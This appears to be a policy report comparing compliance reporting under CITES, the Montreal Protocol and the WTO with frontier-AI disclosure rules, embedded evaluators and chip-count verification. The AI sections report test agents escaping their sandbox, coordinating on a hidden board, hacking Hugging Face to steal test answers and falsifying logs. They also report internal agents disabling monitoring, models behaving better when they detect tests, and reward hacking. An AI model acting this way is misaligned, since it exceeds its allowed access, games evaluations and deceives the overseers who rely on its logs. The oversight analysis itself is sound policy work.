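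Trade suspensions can harm the countries they target. At the February 2025 meeting, Oman asked the committee to lift a suspension imposed over its wildlife law, saying it had caused problems in healthcare and other sectors. Oman had passed the law but not the regulations needed to apply it, and the committee refused by seven votes to five, according to the CITES record. The committee was stricter than the OPCW, which restored Syria's rights before Syria had met the original terms.

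### What the wildlife reports are worth

The suspension depends on whether a report arrives, regardless of whether it is true. The permits that Dominica sent in December 2002 covered two years, and it later confirmed orally that they reflected all its trade for five. The secretariat accepted this, apparently without anyone checking it, though it may well have been true, since Dominica is a small island.

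CITES has a partial check, because the exporting and importing countries both report the same shipment and researchers can compare the two reports in a public database. The figures often disagree for innocent reasons, for instance when one country counts the permits it issued and the other counts the animals that arrived. Matching reports can also both be false. If an exporter catches a wild monkey and obtains a permit that describes it as farm-bred, the importing country will probably copy that description into its own report.

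Regulators fear that this has happened in Cambodia, which exports long-tailed macaques for medical research. In November 2025 the secretariat recommended reforms to the country's management of the monkeys' capture, breeding and export. *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the secretariat found little progress a year later and could not "confirm or rule out the occurrence of fraud or corruption" in the trade. Cambodia had been the quickest country to file in 2002, which showed that it could produce a report but not that it issued permits honestly.

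Accurate reports can lead to action. Scientific committees use the trade figures to look for exports that may threaten a species' survival, and can advise the exporting country to change its rules. If the country ignores this advice, the Standing Committee may recommend a ban on trade in that species. The reports therefore have a purpose that the biological weapons forms lack, but an exporter that is taking too many animals has a reason to understate the number.

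### Ozone: reports, status and money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also links reporting to trade, but offers money as well. It controls the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each party reports annually on what it makes, imports, exports and destroys. For a basic case:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

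A country that makes 500 tonnes, imports 300 and exports 200 has consumed 600 tonnes. The reports are due by 30 September of the following year, and the secretariat compares the totals with each country's limit.

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined it. Article 4 lets such a country keep this trade if the parties find that it is in full compliance and it has submitted the same data as a member. Every country has since joined, so the rule now matters mainly for later amendments. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), is due to restrict trade with countries outside it from 2033.

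Article 5 gave a favoured status to developing countries with low consumption. They had ten extra years to meet the original limits, and from 1991 a fund paid for by richer members covered their costs. The secretariat needed data to tell which countries qualified, but many governments had none. Some countries therefore held the status provisionally. In 1994 the parties decided that these countries could lose it if they still failed to report their baseline figures after receiving help. A country that lost the status would have faced earlier deadlines and received no more money from the fund.

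The fund also pays for national ozone offices, whose staff collect the figures. In the filing model, this lowers c, the cost of an honest report, while the threat of losing favoured status increases the penalty for not filing. Reporting has improved greatly since the protocol's poor start, and in recent years all but a few of the 198 parties have filed. Because the help and the threat were introduced together, it is hard to tell which did more to improve reporting. The small number of producers also made reporting easier, since a country that makes no CFCs can get most of its figures from customs records.

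### A banned gas in eastern China

The protocol ended nearly all CFC production worldwide in 2010, and by then countries were already reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount in the air fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before, although the decline should have sped up as old foam and refrigerators leaked less. They calculated that the world was emitting roughly 13,000 tonnes a year more than before, an increase of about a quarter.

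Changes in the winds could explain part of the slowdown, and demolishing old buildings can release CFC-11 from foam made decades earlier. Montzka and colleagues thought neither was enough, and concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Their measurements from remote stations could point to eastern Asia but not to a particular country.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the concentration rises when the wind has crossed a source, and ran weather models backwards from each peak to find where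 the emissions came from. They could not locate the rest of the increase, partly because few stations can detect emissions from places such as India, Africa and South America.

The atmospheric measurements showed how much CFC-11 was escaping and roughly where. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam makers. In 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using the gas, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

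China's government disputed the scale but stepped up inspections, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people involved. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had also fallen sharply. The parties did not suspend any of China's rights, but other governments pressed it publicly, and China may also have wanted to protect its reputation in a treaty that had paid it a great deal to close its CFC plants.

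Nobody has shown that China's national government knew about the illegal production. Companies may have deceived it into making inaccurate declarations, whereas the Soviet Union knowingly left its biological weapons programme out of its own. This may also explain why China reacted so differently from Syria or North Korea when outsiders found a gap in its declarations, since exposing the plants embarrassed the government but did not threaten anything it wanted to keep.

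### HFC-23

The results for HFC-23 are less encouraging. Factories produce this gas unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick plastics. HFC-23 does little harm to the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate more than 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Factories can burn it off at fairly low cost, but earn nothing by doing so unless someone pays them.

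China and India, two of the largest producers of HCFC-22, reported destroying nearly all their HFC-23 by 2017. Stanley and colleagues (2020) compared the reported cuts with atmospheric measurements in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*. The cuts implied global emissions of about 2,400 tonnes in 2017, but the measurements showed nearly 16,000 tonnes in 2018, then the highest on record. Later measurements suggest that emissions peaked at about 17,000 tonnes in 2019 and fell to about 14,000 by 2023, still several times what the reports implied.

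The technology for destroying HFC-23 seems to work. Rust and colleagues (2024) released a known amount of another gas beside a factory in the Netherlands to calculate how much HFC-23 was escaping, and found that the factory was destroying almost all of the HFC-23 it produced. Some factories elsewhere may be switching off their incinerators, or there may be sources that no government reports. The atmospheric data can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

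The emissions of 2018 probably broke no treaty obligation. The Kigali Amendment requires its members to destroy HFC-23 from these factories "to the extent practicable", but China and India did not join it until 2021. The emissions since then are harder to excuse. So far, detection has not led to the quick correction that followed the CFC-11 findings. Illegal CFC-11 plants were competing with law-abiding foam makers, whereas established chemical companies would have to pay to destroy HFC-23.

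### Subsidies that members do not report

Membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is one of the most valuable that any regime offers, since its 166 members get access to one another's markets on agreed terms. Members do not lose it for failing to report. They must notify the WTO of their subsidies to industry, in practice every two years, so that other governments can see which foreign companies receive state help. About a quarter of members failed to do so in 1995, and more than half failed in some rounds of the late 2010s. In recent rounds, roughly half had still not reported long after the deadline.

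Some small governments lack the staff to collect the information. Larger ones may harm their own interests by reporting, because a subsidy notification can help a rival build a legal case or justify a special tariff. Under WTO rules, notifying a subsidy does not amount to admitting it is illegal, but a rival that learns of a subsidy this way can still investigate it.

Notifications may also be incomplete. China joined the WTO in 2001 but did not report subsidies by its local governments until 2016. The rules let other members report what a government has left out, and in 2011 the United States submitted a list of nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes and 50 Indian ones. Members can verify each other's notifications this way only if they have enough money and language skills to search another country's laws and budgets.

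In October 2017 the United States proposed penalties for members that do not notify. The European Union, Japan and others joined a revised version the next year. The penalties would increase with the delay:

- After one year, the member's diplomats could not chair WTO bodies, other members could refuse to answer its questions in trade policy reviews, and it would pay a supplement to its budget contribution.
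- After two years, the WTO would label it an "inactive member", and it would speak last in formal meetings.

The idea came from the WTO's existing rules for members that fall behind on their dues. A developing country could avoid the penalties by explaining what it was unable to report and asking for help.

India, Cuba and the African Group replied in a 2019 paper that many developing countries lack the capacity to meet complicated reporting duties, and that penalties would not build it. They also complained that rich members left gaps in their own notifications, and that small groups of countries still negotiated in private. The capacity argument is persuasive for a government with a handful of trade officials, but much less so for India, which has a large and experienced trade ministry.

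The proposed penalties were weak for members with valuable subsidies to hide. Losing the chance to chair a committee might embarrass a diplomat, but it wouldn't cost a steel company any money. In the filing model, L would stay small and c large, so members would probably submit more notifications that left out their most sensitive programmes. Suspending market access would be a stronger threat, but it would also hurt companies and consumers in the countries imposing it, and no major member has proposed it for missing notifications.

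The members had still not adopted the penalties when trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The WTO still makes such decisions by consensus, so members that fail to notify can block any penalty.

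## Frontier-model reporting: what AI developers must file and who checks it

Reporting rules for AI apply mainly to companies, because companies build nearly all *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. The rules are new, and the consequences of ignoring them vary widely. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and California can sue it for a penalty. A company risks only its reputation if it ignores the agreement that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

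### What companies file, and what they lose if they don't

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

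A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one accepted way to meet these duties. Those that sign its safety chapter write a *safety framework*, which explains how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous and what they will do if it is. They send it to the AI Office, along with a report on each new model's risks and tests. Deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

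The AI Office does not have to approve a report before the model goes on sale, so a company can enter the market with a poor one. The Commission can later demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Supplying false or incomplete information is one of the grounds for a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is almost no record of how the Commission uses them.

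California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (MultiState, 2025). They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or less if lives are in immediate danger. The state may share these incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public has no right to see them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

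The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which a company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in within 20 minutes. The maximum European fine would cost the same company about $900 million, or 11 days' revenue. The formal loss L in the filing model is therefore very small for a large developer in California, unless bad publicity or other lawsuits add to it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing California's SB 53, reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

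The Hiroshima framework is voluntary. The G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how organisations follow it. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them.

The White House agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is also voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They also promised to make sure their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign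 voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

| Scheme | What companies file | Who receives it | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | EU AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover (or €15 million if higher), possible withdrawal of the model |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, summaries of internal risks, critical incidents | The public for the first two, the state for the rest | Up to $1 million per violation |
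| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework, incidents | The public for the first, the state for the second | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Hiroshima framework | Answers to a questionnaire | OECD, which publishes them | None |
| White House commitment | Auditors' reports | The company's own board | None announced |

Only the European scheme makes market access depend on disclosure, and the link is loose because the Commission would have to decide to remove a model already in use. California and New York can penalise a company but not exclude it. The other two schemes rely on reputation. President Trump called the White House commitment "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The commitment is hardly a disclosure rule, because a company can meet it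 by reporting to its own directors.

### What companies have filed so far

Twenty organisations took part in the first round of the Hiroshima framework, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a private school. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part. A voluntary questionnaire seems to attract companies that already publish a good deal about themselves, and a few that want publicity.

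About two dozen companies had signed the European code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way. Fourteen months later, Meta signed the White House commitment. Downs and his co-authors would expect a company to prefer the agreement that requires less of it, though a company would also find it hard to refuse the president's invitation to sign.

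The safety frameworks that companies have published are mostly vague. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French research group, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on every point from the other frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies had failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or to specify which model capabilities would lead them to pause development.

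The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers a wider range of subjects, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. This drop may exaggerate the decline in transparency, because the researchers revised their questions and assessed a different set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that companies can disclose far more than most of them do, but IBM does not build frontier models and probably has fewer secrets to protect.

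Both exercises grade what companies have written, as FATF's technical ratings grade countries' laws, and neither shows how well a company controls its models. In California, it is hard to tell even whether the filings required by law are adequate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53.

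### The Hugging Face breach

The hearing was about a cyberattack that no person had ordered. That summer, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are systems that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents used a software flaw to reach the internet without permission. Around 1,200 of them found a hidden message board where agents were leaving each other notes. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test answers. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

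OpenAI announced a breach of Hugging Face's servers on 21 July and said its system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get in (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

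An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's internal data without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
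- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first and third did not apply because nobody was hurt. The second did not apply because the law reserves the word "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The fourth came closer to applying, because the agents had falsified logs, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, so a stricter official might have decided that the exclusion did not apply. That official would still have had to show that the incident revealed a higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish from a theft of test answers.

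The threshold therefore depends mostly on how much harm has already occurred. This spares the state reports of every minor fault, and the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But when a technology has not yet caused a catastrophe, the most warning is likely to come from incidents that did little damage. The law also did not cover later disclosures that models from Anthropic and Meta had got into other organisations' systems.

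California had considered a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits by outsiders, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), a change that would also bind its competitors.

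OpenAI did notify the European authorities. However, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require companies to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The Commission may use its general powers to examine a model, but a company meets its reporting duty by submitting its own account.

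Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI and from outside researchers it chose to give access to. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a report on the breach in late August. OpenAI restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At its request, they agreed not to assess its safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Their report therefore covers the agents' actions in detail but contains very little about OpenAI's own conduct.

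California learned more once it could compel answers. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month for details of its model security (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

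If those figures are right and the two counts use the same definition, the public record was at most about one-third complete. OpenAI may have had no legal duty to publish the rest. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach. Bonta is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not over a missing incident report.

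The size of the penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. In its complaint, the state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. That would total only $400,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but it could be far more if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged conduct.

GovAI makes seven recommendations. Three would close the gaps this case exposed by requiring companies to report near misses, to report incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use, and to accept independent investigations of serious incidents. The brief also proposes rules on which data companies must keep, better ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and checks that companies have fixed their faults.

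Its remaining proposal is to try out *safe harbours*, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. In the filing model, this lowers c, what a company loses by being honest. That might matter because the lawsuit may lead other developers to conclude that each incident they admit to will end up in a complaint. But if the protection also covered what a company had concealed, it would lower L as well and defeat its purpose. California would also get little from hundreds of near-miss reports if nobody had time to read them, which is roughly what has happened to the biological weapons forms.

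### Honest reports that are wrong

A company can report its test results truthfully and still mislead the regulator about how its model will behave, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests, it will misbehave in about ten of the remaining 100, and the company will report an overall rate of 1 per cent. The rate in ordinary use could be ten times higher.

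An auditor who repeated the tests would probably get the same 1 per cent. Reviewers of methane inventories face the same difficulty, but they can use aircraft to measure the gas directly. Nobody has an equally independent way to measure how a model will behave when it detects no monitoring.

In 2025 Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to train its o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers varied this awareness and found that it reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions another result from the two organisations'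 joint work, that as training continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader would prefer over what the user asked for.

One response is to watch what models do in real work inside the company, where there is no test for them to recognise. This relies on logs and monitoring software, which the models may be able to tamper with. The agents in the Hugging Face breach faked some of their logs. Boone also cites the attorney general's complaint, according to which OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Inspectors of AI developers therefore have to consider that the model may have falsified the records, as well as the developer, whereas nuclear inspectors only have to consider the operator.

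Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to be present much earlier in development. Until recently, companies mostly gave them the finished model shortly before release. The paper contends that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone will not reveal gaps in those procedures. Apollo has an interest in arguing for earlier involvement because it wants to do the work, but the timing of the breach supports its argument.

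### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October 2026 that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the approach will create meaningful oversight.

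The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank must let the examiner in. METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation, and their main power is to publish. Even so, they can check the company's statements against what they see, which the AI Office cannot do by reading a model report.

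OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would also give outsiders employee-level access. The pilot it announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

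Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and will look at four things:

- whether training rewards such behaviour;
- whether tests can bring it out;
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally;
- whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

Transluce has a narrower task and less time. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). This could help with honest but wrong reports, because it examines the quality of the tests as well as their results. Six weeks is short, though, given that about two months passed between OpenAI noticing irregular activity in May and announcing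 the breach.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four groups are good choices and credits OpenAI for running the pilot without being forced to, but he thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its White House commitment and did not mention the stronger pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from that pledge.

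The agreed scope is the main weakness, as it was for the nuclear inspectors at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Assessors can miss a problem even if the AI company is hiding nothing, because the people who set the scope may not know where the problem is. Apollo obtained one useful safeguard, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers of its reports should then be able to tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or could not look, as they can with the IAEA's conclusions.

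Independence may be hard to maintain in such a small field, because frontier companies would often like to hire the people who know enough to check them. OpenAI's rules include "cool off periods" and disclosure of conflicts of interest. *Trust but Verify* shows why these rules are needed. Of its 13 writers and five advisers, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives the incident reports.

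The auditors promised at the White House are even less clearly defined. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have now agreed to some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

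Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do them. Unlike a country under FATF evaluation, each company picks its own auditor, whose reports go to the company's board.

The White House commitment says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. On the day he signed it, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development.

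## Compute declarations: what could be counted and checked

Several research groups have proposed that states or companies declare their compute, because outsiders can count the chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and together use as much electricity as a town. A developer ought to know how many it owns, though it may be mistaken in good faith about how its model will behave.

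No international body collects such declarations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar rule in US export controls. Data centres with a special approval must keep an inventory of their chips and report on it twice a year.

### What a declaration would contain

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies and cloud providers declare the large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, which leaves out universities and small firms. A declaration of use would include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data and the code.

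The scheme adapts the one used in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would check that declared work happened as described and broke no rules. They would also check that declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that there were no undeclared clusters. A cheat would exploit the weakest check, so strengthening the others would achieve little.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for an AI counterpart to each. She discusses three in detail and rates how feasible they are:

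- **A public database: high.** The IAEA automatically collects news, trade announcements and scientific papers, which its analysts then check. Independent researchers could do the same for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reports: medium.** Developers would add items such as compute totals to the documents they already publish. This depends on their willingness, as the Hiroshima questionnaire does.
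- **Hardware inventories: low.** Each data centre would list its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems in a confidential report. No international body has the power to demand one.

The rating is low more because of politics than because chips are hard to count. Data centres already have procedures for replacing broken chips, so most operators probably have a list of their chips. A government could also demand inventories from companies on its own territory without waiting for an international agency.

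| Declared item | Outside evidence | What works now | What needs development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Factory, sales and shipping records, counts on site | Registers and physical counts | Remote location checks that a state could not defeat |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, building permits | Finding large sites | Finding small sites |
| Large training runs | Activity logs, power and network measurements, re-running samples | Interviews and whistleblowers | Sensors and computers that both sides trust |
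| Purpose | The owner's line of business, tests of the model | Rough plausibility checks | Confidential tests of models and code |

### Finding the chips

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

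New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips. They propose recording each chip at the factory and tracking it from there, instead of starting with data centres, most of which contain no AI chips. They think a register of owners and locations could be ready within a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, states that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through traceable channels.

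Chips are harder to track once they are on sale, because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of paperwork checks as low. A register would also depend on sellers knowing who their customers are, and the shell-company experiments give little reason to be confident that they would.

Visits are more effective but take a lot of labour. Inspectors also need to check that the machines work. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had used non-working replicas to stand in for servers already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a less labour-intensive but untried alternative, in which the inspecting agency picks a serial number at random and the owner has a day or two to send that chip to a nearby embassy.

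A server at a known place could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and report that Nvidia is developing such a system.

They rate the method highly effective, but their main concern is smuggling. Scher and Thiergart, who worry about states, wrote in 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that continuing to build powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. In March 2026 MIRI's *Summary* of their work still warned that existing chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from faking the reply. The *Summary* agrees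 that inspectors could start counting chips in person almost immediately.

The US export control agency has too few staff to count millions of chips, most of which belong to private companies. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore let exporters or accredited auditors do much of the counting. Unless the agency chose or supervised the auditors itself, they would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors AI developers have agreed to hire.

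### A chip balance

Inspectors could check a declared stock of chips with the same kind of calculation that the IAEA uses for nuclear material. Suppose a company starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, sells 5,000 and retires 3,000. It should have 112,000. If inspectors count only 110,000, then 2,000 chips, or 1.8 per cent, are unaccounted for.

Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Together the missing chips can therefore perform:

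2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At that rate they would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A gap of less than 2 per cent in one company's accounts would leave out enough computing power to train two such models a year.

The gap could still be an honest mistake. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a company with 112,000 chips would replace about 500 a year. Even if it had recorded none of those replacements, three-quarters of the gap would remain. But the study's rate is based on only about five replacements a year, so the rate elsewhere could easily be higher. Some chips may also be in transit, back with the manufacturer for repair, or recorded at the wrong building.

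Inspectors can resolve such a gap more easily than one at a plutonium plant, where the measurements are uncertain. Chips can be counted exactly and have serial numbers, so a good register would give inspectors a list of 2,000 specific chips to ask about. They would not need to count the whole stock. If 2,000 of the 112,000 listed chips were missing, a random sample of 170 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

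Inspectors would need a larger sample to distinguish a gap of this size from ordinary breakage. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about 18 chips missing, compared with four or five if unrecorded replacements were the only cause.

In the filing model, p is therefore close to 1 for a company that lists thousands of chips it no longer has. Sampling the list cannot find chips that were never on it. The balance can reveal some of those, but only if inspectors have independent records of what the company received.

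A small percentage error also matters more in a larger stock. An error of 1 per cent in the world total would be 202,000 chips. Running together at the same speed, they would reach the EU threshold in about a day and a half.

### Power use and satellite images

Large data centres are hard to hide because satellite images can show their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below, though the test included only four of these smaller sites. The 2,000 missing chips would draw only about 2 megawatts, so this method might not find them.

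Electricity records have a similar limit. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but so do many ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, the search for undeclared sites will fail before other kinds of verification do. They used public research, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

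Researchers have already compared the permit for an AI data centre's power plant with satellite measurements. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the gas turbines that power SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, which had about 770,000 chips and needed nearly 1,000 megawatts. After February 2026 the turbines emitted an average of 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. The permit implied about 47 kg an hour, so the measured rate was about 19 times the expected one, with a 95 per cent range of 11 to 26.

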